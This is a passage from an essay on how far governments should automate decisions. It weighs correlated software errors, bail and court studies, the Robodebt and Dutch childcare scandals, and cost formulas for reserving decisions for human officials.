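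Their main evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue. These governments need less tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and they tend to be less responsive to everyone else. But Norway has been rich in oil for decades and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Political scientists also dispute the general pattern. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts and found little sign that oil had made them less democratic. However, even oil states need human soldiers and officials, so evidence from them may understate how unresponsive a government could become if it needed neither.

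The political influence of pensioners is another reason for doubt. They do little paid work, and few of them could fight, but politicians in democracies court them because they vote. This suggests that formal rights can protect people whose work nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old. Nobody has tested whether voting rights would survive in a country where hardly anyone was needed for work or fighting.

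Firms would still need customers even if they no longer needed workers. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, but most people get the money they spend by working. A government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on the government for their living, which would give it leverage over them just as it stopped needing them. Protecting the payments from political interference would be a better response to this risk than not making them.

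### A thousand officials and one model

Automation also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose a new benefit rule contains an ambiguous phrase, and 1,000 officials each interpret it once. If each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong, they make 50 mistakes on average. If one model with the same 5% chance of error applies a single interpretation to all 1,000 cases, the average is also 50, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000.

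More generally, if $n$ decisions each have a probability $p$ of being wrong, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two errors, the variance of the number of mistakes is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

The standard deviation is the square root of this. If the officials err independently, $\rho$ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 7, so they will almost always make between 30 and 70 mistakes. If $\rho$ is only 0.1, perhaps because the officials took the same training course, the standard deviation is about 69. For the single model, $\rho$ is 1 and the standard deviation is about 218.

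An instrumentalist who cared only about the average would have no preference between the officials and the model. But an appeals office that can handle 100 cases a month would need about two weeks to clear 50 mistakes and ten months to clear 1,000.

Correlated errors also make second opinions less useful. If three independent officials each err 5% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time, but three identical copies of a model that errs 1% of the time will still be wrong 1% of the time. This comparison overstates the officials' advantage, because real people share prejudices and find the same cases hard.

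Using a different company's model as a check may help less than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

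Uniform mistakes are easier to correct once somebody finds them. An office can rerun every case the model decided, whereas 50 scattered human mistakes may never come to light. But somebody still has to find the mistake, and Robodebt repeated the same faulty averaging for about four years.

The same concern applies to people who only take an AI's advice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno connect it to research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. This can leave society worse off even though the algorithm makes each of them more accurate. They also cite experiments in which generative AI improved individuals' writing or ideas but made different people's work more alike. Those experiments mostly concern creative work, so they don't show that officials who consult the same model make the same mistakes. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think the effect will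 depend partly on how similar the models are, how much they adapt to each user and how closely people follow them.

They also point out that AI advice can widen access to expertise, improve poor decisions and show people options they hadn't considered. It helps the woman who can't afford a lawyer in this way. If ten thousand claimants use the same model to challenge their refusals, they may all miss the same argument, but without the model most might not have challenged theirs at all. A society may correct more mistakes overall even if its members' opinions become more alike.

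An independent check is also difficult because it requires people whose judgment is still independent. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that developers can remove AI-written text from training data, but they can't undo AI's influence on the people who write the rest. A clerk who has followed a model for years may repeat its mistakes after someone turns it off.

### Whether people would let it happen

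Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out resistance. He says that in these scenarios feedback loops only ever make the problem worse and society is a passive audience. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised opposition, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who won limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than the Luddites did.

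Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union because their laws and worker protections differ. This matters for reversibility, because a country that regretted automating its courts could learn from one that hadn't automated its own. He adds that fear of AI could provoke a political upheaval that changes how AI develops. He calls this a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before any of the technical breakthroughs people fear.

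This is a good objection to any confident forecast that people will quietly become irrelevant. It is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss regulation, redistribution and protest. They expect these to fail because the more money a limit on AI costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and because countries that adopt such limits may fall behind those that don't. They therefore regard most limits as stopgaps, though possibly important ones.

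Their best reply is that resistance that would succeed today might fail in thirty years. Strikes work because employers need workers, and mass protests often succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot, so both become weaker as AI replaces workers and soldiers. The Luddites are a discouraging precedent, since the British government sent thousands of troops against them and the machines stayed. Jedlička himself accepts that a gradual scenario could continue for a long time before any revolt, and that a government that suppresses unrest may end up stronger.

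Even if Jedlička is right that people will resist, a society still has reason to keep some human capacity to make decisions in reserve. Suppose voters become angry about wrongful refusals and elect a government that promises to return benefit decisions to people. The government can keep that promise only if there are people who know how to make those decisions.

### How much capacity to keep

Keeping the ability to correct and take back decisions may require far fewer human decisions than keeping a high human share. In 2013 the US aviation regulator was concerned that constant use of autopilots could weaken pilots' ability to recover from an emergency. It encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, but didn't ask them to give up autopilots.

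Suppose the ten benefits offices, which together handle a million claims a year, keep 200 people who can decide claims. These people spend most of their time on appeals and home visits, but each also decides 100 randomly chosen claims a year without seeing the software's answer. The human share is only 2% of claims by number. But if each person working full time could decide 2,000 claims a year, they could take over 40% of all claims in an emergency, beginning with the refusals.

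Their ordinary work would also let the offices notice if the software got worse. They would decide about 385 claims a week and normally disagree with the software on about 23. If the software began getting 30% of claims wrong, they would disagree on more than 120, and the offices would know within a week or two that something had changed.

A hundred claims a year may not be enough to keep anyone in practice. The Polish doctors did an average of 34 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after it arrived, and their detection rate still fell. The offices would have to test their reserve staff and give them more cases if their results got worse.

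The staff would also need the authority to stop the software, access to the claimants' records, and a contract that lets the offices leave the vendor. They would need secure funding too, because a reserve looks idle in a good year and is an obvious thing to cut. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that prevent future problems, so that governments can't spend the money on the latest crisis. That seems excessive for a benefits office, but a legal minimum number of trained staff might have much the same effect.

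A high human share wouldn't guarantee any of this. People could decide 90% of claims and still have no way to pay them if the payment software failed. They could also decide all the easy claims and forget how to handle the difficult ones.

A reserve of clerks would do little about the third mechanism, since it gives citizens no power over a government that no longer needs them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about that danger, people would also have to keep control of elections, taxes, the police and the army, including the power to decide whether the reserve continues. That is a strong reason to keep people in charge of those few institutions, but they wouldn't need to decide every rent claim.

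## What human decision-making costs and how much people will pay for it

Keeping 200 trained people in reserve costs much less than having people decide every claim. Wages and waiting times are easy to add up, but the biggest drawback of having people decide may be their mistakes, which are hard to compare with software's.

### Comparing judges with software when some results are missing

An American judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether he will miss his court date or commit another crime. She finds out only if she releases him. If she jails him, researchers can't check whether software would have been right to release him. They can't safely assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same age and criminal record, because the judge may have jailed him for something missing from the records, such as a gang tattoo. If so, he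 was probably a worse risk than they were.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, avoided part of this problem because New York City assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants, and the two groups are alike on average. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge releases 80. The software then picks 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released. Because the lenient judge released all 80, the records show whether each of them came to court. If 12 of the strict judge's 80 missed court and only 9 of the software's 80 did, the software was better at choosing whom to jail.

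This method can't assess the release of people whom even the lenient judge jailed. For those people, Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how much the judges had learned from information the software lacked. No court was using the software, but in simulations it could have reduced crime (here mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

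*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, explains that the law also made the comparison easier, because bail judges were supposed to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. A sentencing judge may also care about deterrence and what the offender deserves, so software that predicts reoffending better than the judge does wouldn't necessarily choose better sentences.

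The New York judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people arrested for minor offenses. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it copied their usual policy without their inconsistency. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, has since described how the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

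Later comparisons are less favourable to software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study in which Ashesh Rambachan used the same New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing human decisions where those mistakes occurred was a clear improvement, but whether it was better to replace all human decisions depended on how bad one thinks it is to jail somebody unnecessarily.

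In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2024) analysed the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings. Judges saw the score in a random subset of the 1,891 cases and followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. They made about as many mistakes with it as without it. The score alone would have done worse than the judges, because it recommended cash bail too often for people who wouldn't have reoffended. It was a simple points system based on nine factors, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues had built a machine-learning model for their study, so whether software beats judges depends a great deal on which software a court uses.

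### What it costs to let judges overrule a score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who often overruled a risk score. The researchers compared each judge's decisions with the results of releasing the same share of defendants by score alone, so that leniency wouldn't be mistaken for lack of skill. The judges' discretion raised the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by tossing a coin to decide when to overrule the score.

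But 10% of the judges, about six of the 62, did better than the score and were also fairer. In a survey, these judges said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, which the score didn't include. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release.

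The court would do best to let only the six skilled judges overrule the score, but it would struggle to pick them in advance. They had about the same experience and politics as the others, and the only notable difference was that fewer had worked in law enforcement. The court would have to choose them by their records, which take many cases to build.

Some harmful human decisions may have more to do with fear of blame than with poor prediction. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Perhaps judges felt safer releasing a defendant because they could cite the recommendation if he committed a crime.

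### When people and software decide together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found that people working with AI usually don't outperform the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

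People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to start with, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

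A government that wants a person to have the final say faces a problem, because the person helps most where the software is weakest and makes decisions worse where it is strongest, while the government pays her wages in both cases.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, since the better of two noisy scores is often the luckier one. All the experiments predate current models, and in over 95% of the systems they tested, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments divided the task between people and software in advance. Their results were better on average, but three are too few to establish much.

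### Four minutes for a court judgment

A more recent study comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which the court should grant only if the papers meet certain requirements. Court staff handle as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, although a file is about 55 pages long.

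In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had law students audit 188 judgments the court had granted. The court should have refused 4% of them outright, for instance because the debt was too old to sue over. It should have reduced the amount in 10% and asked for corrections first in 32%.

The researchers then gave 66 law students similar files to review. Some had help from software built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. The software made a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. The table averages the published results across the seven requirements.

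| Reviewer | Average accuracy | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% | 5.8 minutes |
| Software alone | 93% | Not reported |
| Students with software | 94% | 4.3 minutes |

Here students using the software did at least as well as the software alone, perhaps because checking a quoted passage is much quicker than finding it. They sometimes accepted bad advice on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the software's mistakes.

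The table also gives a rough estimate of the time needed to keep a human in this job. Reviewing 30,000 cases with the software's help would take about 2,100 hours a year. If the extra percentage point of accuracy is real, it would prevent about 2,100 mistakes, or one for each hour of work. Most of these mistakes would be minor. The difference between the students with software and the software alone also isn't statistically significant, so the true benefit could be zero.

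Doing the job carefully without software costs more, but not enormously more. The students who audited the court's judgments took about 14 minutes per case, ten more than the court's staff. Assuming a lawyer's time costs $100 an hour, the extra ten minutes would cost about $17 a case, or $500,000 a year. If these longer reviews caught three-quarters of the roughly 1,200 judgments a year that the court should have refused, each one caught would cost about $560. That seems a reasonable price for protecting someone's wages from a claim that the law doesn't allow.

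The court's error rate is therefore partly a result of its budget. Software looks better when compared with a lawyer who has four minutes than with one who has 14. But if nobody is going to pay for the other ten minutes, the lawyer with four minutes is the right comparison.

Delay is also a drawback. If the woman who lost her job has rent due in ten days, a careful decision in six weeks may be worth less to her than a quick one that she can appeal.

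### Legal questions without an agreed answer

Default judgments suit software because most of the requirements concern facts that a reader can look up. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. GPT-4.1 was over 97% accurate at extracting details such as dates and the parties' names, but the models averaged below 40% on legal reasoning. When another language model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from human examiners' marks. Newer models would probably do better. But the judges also complained that the text looked legitimate until they read it carefully, and better writing could make that problem worse.

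Two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing invented material, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. One of the judges had attributed made-up quotations to the defendants.

Some differences between judges and models aren't clearly mistakes on either side. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy didn't, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students behaved like the model. People who think judges should apply the law without favour will prefer the model's decisions here, and people who value mercy will prefer the judges'. So in a case like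 this, an error rate can't measure whether human judges decide worse than the model, or by how much.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Researchers usually test carefully built software, but governments have used much worse. Australia's government pursued 433,000 people for debts using Robodebt, a system with an error that anyone could have found by checking the calculation by hand.

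Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other half. Robodebt would spread her A$26,000 in earnings evenly over all 26 fortnights and count A$1,000 as income in each, including the 13 when she had no job. She would then receive a demand to repay benefits she was entitled to.

Before Robodebt, officials investigated mismatches between tax and benefit records, and might contact a recipient's employer. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

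The Royal Commission that reported in 2023 blamed people for most of this. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way would need a change in the law, but the proposal to cabinet left this out. When tribunal members later ruled that debts were unlawful, the department didn't appeal, which avoided a public court ruling on the whole scheme. The government did not concede that the method was unlawful until 2019, when it faced a case in the Federal Court.

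The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. The government has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims. A parliamentary committee said in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned a month later.

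Software played a smaller part in the Dutch scandal than many accounts suggest. A risk model selected applications for officials to check, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the country's data protection authority found unlawful. Officials then reviewed the selected files by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they had no information about why the model had selected a file. Other families came under suspicion without the model, because investigators suspected their childcare agency. Officials and courts then read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit, even if they had left only a small part of their own contribution unpaid.

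| Source of the harm | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Correctly carried out a bad calculation | Directed extra suspicion at people without Dutch nationality |
| Rule | Averaging had no legal basis | Small errors led to repayment in full |
| Officials and ministers | Left legal warnings out and kept defending the scheme | Treated whole groups of parents as fraudsters |
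| Outside checks | Tribunal rulings didn't stop the scheme | The highest administrative court upheld the harsh reading until 2019 |

In Australia, removing officials from individual cases clearly contributed to the harm. An officer who called the woman's employer would have learned that she earned nothing while on benefits. Officers also couldn't have pursued 20,000 people a week, even if they had checked badly.

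The Dutch case gives much less support to human decision-making, because people examined the files, stopped payments and rejected objections, and judges upheld their decisions. Having people make more of the decisions under the same rule would have produced many of the same injustices. A fair model would have been an improvement because it would have spread the injustices more evenly between citizens and foreigners, but parents would still have suffered them.

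Both scandals show that a government may keep using a bad system for years after people have complained about it, so the results of a careful experiment are a poor guide to what a hurried ministry will do. A minister who cites the Los Angeles study to support her own system should have to show that somebody has tested hers as thoroughly. Neither scandal shows, however, that software generally decides worse than people.

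### What people pay to hold a decision

People may want humans to make decisions even if humans cost more and make more mistakes. Economists have measured something similar: how much people will pay to make a decision themselves.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, 2014) describes a laboratory experiment in which one member of each pair could choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, or could hand both choices to her partner. More effort made the project more likely to succeed but cost more. She had to state the minimum effort she would require from her partner before handing over control. At that level, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her.

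Each option amounted to a gamble with known payments and chances of success. The researchers later offered her the same two gambles with no decision right attached and asked how much money each was worth to her. If she had cared only about the money, she would have valued them equally. On average, people valued the gamble they had required for giving up control about 17% more than the gamble they got by keeping control, so they had been willing to forgo that difference to stay in charge.

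David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler found a similar premium in a 2014 study that let participants bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman tested whether a rule works better when people choose it. Participants played a game in which each player gained by cheating the other, but both did better if neither cheated than if both did. Groups voted on whether to add a penalty for cheating. A computer then randomly determined whether the vote counted and, if it didn't, whether to add the penalty.

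This let the researchers compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same penalty, but whose group had either chosen it or had it imposed. Without that comparison, they could not have ruled out that groups that chose the penalty cooperated more only because they had more cooperative members. The penalty's effect on cooperation was about 40% larger when the group had chosen it.

Neither Bartling's team nor Dal Bó's tested AI. Participants who gave up control in Bartling's experiment gave it to another person, and Dal Bó's computer only chose at random. Applying the 17% figure to AI judges would also confuse having the power to decide with being subject to a decision. A clerk might pay to keep her power to refuse claims, but a claimant doesn't have that power whether a clerk or a program decides.

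Dal Bó's result is more relevant to citizens, since it suggests that people cooperate more under rules they have chosen. Even an instrumentalist should count this as a benefit of voting, but it may come from voting on the rule, whoever applies it afterwards. If a town voted to let software allocate its parking permits, residents might cooperate with the software because they had chosen it.

### What people say about AI judges, officials and politicians

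Surveys measure attitudes to AI more directly, though their results depend a lot on the question. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. About 51% of the Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of British respondents and 60% of Americans were opposed. The survey took place before ChatGPT was released, and few respondents can have had a clear idea of how an algorithm would do the job. Some of the support probably reflected dislike of politicians.

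The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asks people about AI more regularly in its Global Dialogues. Each round covers about a thousand people in more than 60 countries. In 2025, participants expressed more trust in AI chatbots than in their elected representatives. But people can trust a chatbot to explain a tax form without wanting it to decide how much tax they owe. The survey is also of little use for comparing individual countries, since it averages only about 17 participants in each. And because participants answer online, it misses people without internet access, who may have the most trouble with automated services.

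Choice experiments are more informative because they make people trade one feature for another. Laszlo Horvath and colleagues (2023) showed 2,143 people in Britain descriptions of systems for processing visas or parking permits. The systems varied in human involvement, accuracy, cost and whether applicants could appeal. More human involvement generally made a system more acceptable, but so did greater accuracy, lower cost and a way to appeal. For parking permits, people preferred limited human input to giving officials a lot of discretion. Human involvement did little to make up for a system's other faults, such as inaccuracy.

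In experiments with 1,822 participants, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2023) found that people expected algorithmic judges to be cheaper and faster, but trusted human judges more. Trust in the algorithms was especially low in emotionally complex cases.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, also found that people consider human judges fairer than AI ones. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and gave decisions people could interpret. It seemed to depend mostly on the belief that a human judge would be more accurate and thorough, and less on whether the judge could understand the person in front of them. This suggests that much of the preference for human judges would disappear if people came to believe that AI judges made fewer mistakes.

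Support for automation also depends on which humans would otherwise decide. Susan Miller and Lael Keiser (2021) found that Black Americans favoured automated traffic enforcement more when the alternative was a police force with few Black officers. Someone who expects an official to be prejudiced has good reason to prefer automated enforcement.

People may still prefer a human decision-maker when accuracy can't be the reason. In a 2026 lecture, Eric Posner, co-author of *Judge AI*, discussed close cases that could go either way. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* quotes him as saying, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A coin toss is equally accurate whoever makes it, so he must want something else, perhaps someone the public can hold to account.

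### Why preferences are weak evidence of value

Survey respondents can say they prefer human decisions without giving anything up to get them. Someone who says she wants a human to decide her benefit claim hasn't agreed to wait six weeks for the decision or to pay more tax. Even in the choice experiments, nobody had to live with the system they chose. An office could learn more by offering claimants an automated decision today or a clerk's decision in two weeks, and recording which they choose. It would have to tell them how often each gets claims wrong, because otherwise their choices would partly reflect guesses about accuracy.

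People's willingness to pay for something doesn't prove that it is morally valuable. Some patients would pay to avoid a doctor of another race, and a hospital shouldn't treat this as a reason to accommodate them. Many people in a dictatorship may prefer not to vote, but this doesn't show that voting would be worthless to them. Lovett and Zuehl's argument about the flawless algorithm doesn't depend on how many people share their intuition, although it would be weaker if almost nobody did.

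If people don't trust automated decisions, they may stop applying for benefits or obeying the rules, and governments should count that as a drawback of automation. If people care who decides their claims, giving them what they want has some value even if they can't justify the preference. How much value it has depends partly on who is harmed, because the voters who insist on human bail judges are mostly not the people those judges jail by mistake.

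Preferences may also change as people get used to automation. In experiments published in 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In an earlier study, they found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make mistakes. So experience could make people more comfortable with AI officials or turn them against the first ones that fail.

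Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* is a satire set in a world where algorithms have always made the decisions and institutions are starting to hire people instead. Its narrator worries that human minds are black boxes and that two people often decide the same case differently. When pathologists judged the severity of the same biopsy twice, the correlation between their judgments was only 0.63. Readers who accept that record in hospitals today, but would hesitate to introduce a new technology with the same record, may be attached to human judgment mainly because they are used to it.

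That doesn't settle who is right, because people can also get used to a loss. Someone who has never had a person listen to her claim may not miss it, just as people who have never voted may not miss voting. To learn whether familiarity explains the preference, researchers would need to ask people who have experienced both kinds of decision, ideally with similar results. They would need to do so before the offices that still employ clerks close.

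## Deciding which decisions to reserve for humans

Governments have to choose what to automate before anyone knows how people will feel about the automation once they are used to it. A decision is reserved for humans when a rule requires a human to make it. The simplest approach is to reserve a class of decisions when the value of having humans decide exceeds the loss in decision quality plus the added cost.

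As a formula, the rule is to reserve a decision if

$$V > (e_h - e_s)L + C$$

where $V$ is the value of having a human decide, $e_h$ and $e_s$ are the error rates of humans and software, $L$ is the average cost of an error, and $C$ is the extra cost of human handling.

Suppose clerks get 8% of rent claims wrong and software gets 5% wrong. A mistake costs 2,000 euros on average, and a clerk costs 60 euros more per claim than the software. The clerks' extra mistakes add 0.03 × 2,000 = 60 euros per claim, so reserving the claims for clerks costs an extra 120 euros per claim. For 100,000 claims a year, that comes to 12 million euros.

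Only half of this cost appears in the office's budget. The other 6 million euros comes from 3,000 extra mistakes, and claimants bear much of it.

The answer can change quickly with the error rates. If the clerks got only 4% of claims wrong, reserving a claim would cost 40 euros. If the software's error rate fell to 1% while the clerks' stayed at 8%, reserving a claim would cost 200 euros.

$V$ should leave out any belief that clerks are more accurate, because the error rates already account for accuracy. This matters because much of people's preference for human judges seems to depend on the belief that humans are more accurate.

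The office can also reserve part of a class of decisions for clerks. If the software would refuse 20,000 of the 100,000 claims, having clerks decide only those would cost 2.4 million euros at the same rates. The actual cost could differ, since the claims the software would refuse are probably harder than average for clerks too.

### Whether human judgment can have a price

Many people will think that anyone who asks whether a woman's dignity is worth 120 euros misunderstands dignity. Self-government seems even harder to price, because it belongs to a whole people and nobody can buy more of it for themselves.

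The usual reply is that every budget sets a price anyway. If a government could afford to have clerks decide the claims and chooses not to, it has treated each human decision as worth less than 120 euros. Similarly, the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety projects. It would still have to turn some projects down if it had no such figure.

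The reply is right that governments can't avoid the choice, but the implicit price shows only what a government gave up. The government may have chosen badly or never thought about it. Comparing implicit prices is useful mainly for exposing inconsistency. If a ministry spends an extra 200 euros to have a person decide each planning objection, but won't spend 40 to have a person decide each asylum claim, it needs to explain the difference, whatever dignity is worth.

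Refusing to spend more on a right is also different from agreeing to sell it. A city that may close a polling station to save money still may not sell the votes of the people who used it. Someone can therefore accept that budgets limit how well a state protects self-government and still hold that no saving would justify abolishing it. The weighing rule is better suited to deciding how many claims clerks should decide than whether to replace a parliament.

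Refusing to weigh anything also hurts people. If most of the clerks' 3,000 extra mistakes are wrongful refusals, a couple of thousand people lose their rent money each year to protect everyone's dignity, and they might not feel that their own dignity was protected.

To apply the rule, the office needs to know only whether a human decision is worth more or less than 120 euros. People who disagree about whether it is worth 10 euros or 50 can still agree to automate.

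### Whether every added human decision is worth the same

The formula treats each decision separately, so it works only if one more human decision is always worth the same, however many the office already reserves. In that case, if every claim also costs the same to reserve, the office should reserve all of them or none. It should reserve all 100,000 if a human decision is worth 150 euros, and none if it is worth 100 euros.

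The value of reserving decisions for humans may instead depend on reaching a threshold. Suppose clerks stay skilled enough to take over from the software if they decide 5,000 claims a year, and that this backup is worth 1 million euros. Reserving 5,000 claims costs 600,000 euros, so it is worth doing, but reserving another claim adds no value.

A manager who automated one claim at a time would save 120 euros on each of the first 95,000, so every step would look sensible, but automating the next claim would lose protection worth a million euros. Since nobody knows exactly where such a threshold lies, the office should keep a margin. Reserving 2,000 more claims for humans would bring the cost to 840,000 euros, still less than the protection is worth.

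Another possibility is that human judgment matters more when more is at stake. This seems obvious, but it doesn't by itself justify reserving important decisions, because the clerks' extra mistakes also cost more. Suppose the value of a human decision is 5% of what a mistake would cost. The office should then reserve a decision if

$$0.05L > 0.03L + 60$$

which is true when a mistake costs more than 3,000 euros. Clerks would decide evictions but not ordinary claims. If the value were only 2% of the cost of a mistake, the office should automate everything, and the case for automating would be strongest for the gravest decisions. Someone who wants humans to make the gravest decisions must therefore believe either that humans make them about as well as software does or that the value of human judgment rises faster than the cost of its mistakes.

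The reasons for valuing human decisions imply different answers.

| Reason | How the value grows | What to reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment by someone under the same law | With each person judged | Jury verdicts, and perhaps other punishments |
| Dignity | With each person who wants a human | Decisions for people who ask for one |
| Mercy | With each case where leniency is possible | The power to reduce a punishment |
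| Joint authorship | With the importance of the policy and the number of citizens who share in it | Laws and broad policies |
| Collective moral achievement | Until a people has had an adequate opportunity | Some major moral questions |
| The ability to correct mistakes | Mostly up to a threshold | Enough cases to stay skilled, and control of elections, taxes, police and the army |
| Good results alone | Only through its effects | Whatever humans decide better |

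Of these, only dignity gives much reason to have a clerk decide ordinary rent claims, and only for claimants who want one. If a tenth of claimants asked for a clerk, the extra handling would cost the office 600,000 euros instead of 6 million. Those claimants would also be accepting a clerk's higher risk of error themselves, provided the office told them about it.

A minister may not know which of these reasons is right. If she thinks it 30% likely that being judged by a person is worth 300 euros to a claimant and 70% likely that it is worth nothing, its expected value is 90 euros, and she should automate. This calculation is reasonable if she can reverse the decision next year, but much less so if she can't, because she would lose the chance to act on a better argument.

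### Why a target for the human share fails

A government worried about automation might order each office to raise its human share. The office described earlier, with 900,000 automated renewals and 100,000 claims decided by clerks, could do this by giving clerks 100,000 of the 100-euro renewals. Its human share would double from 10% to 20% by number of decisions, but would rise only from about 85% to 86% by money.

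If handling a renewal also costs an extra 60 euros, the office would spend 6 million euros to have clerks review payments totalling 10 million, and no important decision would be made more carefully. If the office hired no more clerks, the existing ones would give new claims less attention.

The office could also meet the target without giving clerks any work. If it renewed benefits every three months instead of every month, it would make 300,000 automated renewals a year, and the human share of its decisions by number would rise to 25%. It could also raise that share by ending a useful service, such as an automatic check for people who receive too little.

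These are examples of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A target weighted by money is harder to meet with trivial work, but the office could raise that share by adding its building contracts to the count. Combining several weightings would make the target harder to manipulate, though it would still reward decisions that are easy to move.

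It is better to name the decisions that a person must consider, such as every refusal and every demand for repayment. The office then knows what to do, and an auditor can check compliance with planted errors. The office could still get around this rule, for instance by approving a smaller benefit and not counting it as a refusal, so the rule should also cover any decision that gives someone less than she asked for.

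### Minimum human participation

Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider setting a minimum level of human participation in fields such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on what each field needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. They also suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the makeup of decisive coalitions as a measurable part of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

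This suits groups that vote by fixed rules, such as a court or a central bank's interest rate committee. But the number of humans isn't enough to specify a minimum, because their power also depends on the voting rule. If a panel of three humans and two AI systems decides by simple majority, the humans can settle a case alone. If it needs four votes, they can block a decision but can't make one unless at least one AI system agrees.

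The approach fails when people take part without using their own judgement. Three panel members who always follow the software's advice would still meet any minimum for human participation. The approach also fits poorly where people have no time to judge. A crew defending a ship against missiles may have seconds to respond, so the decision worth reserving for humans is whether to switch on the automatic defence, and under what limits.

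### Human rules applied by software

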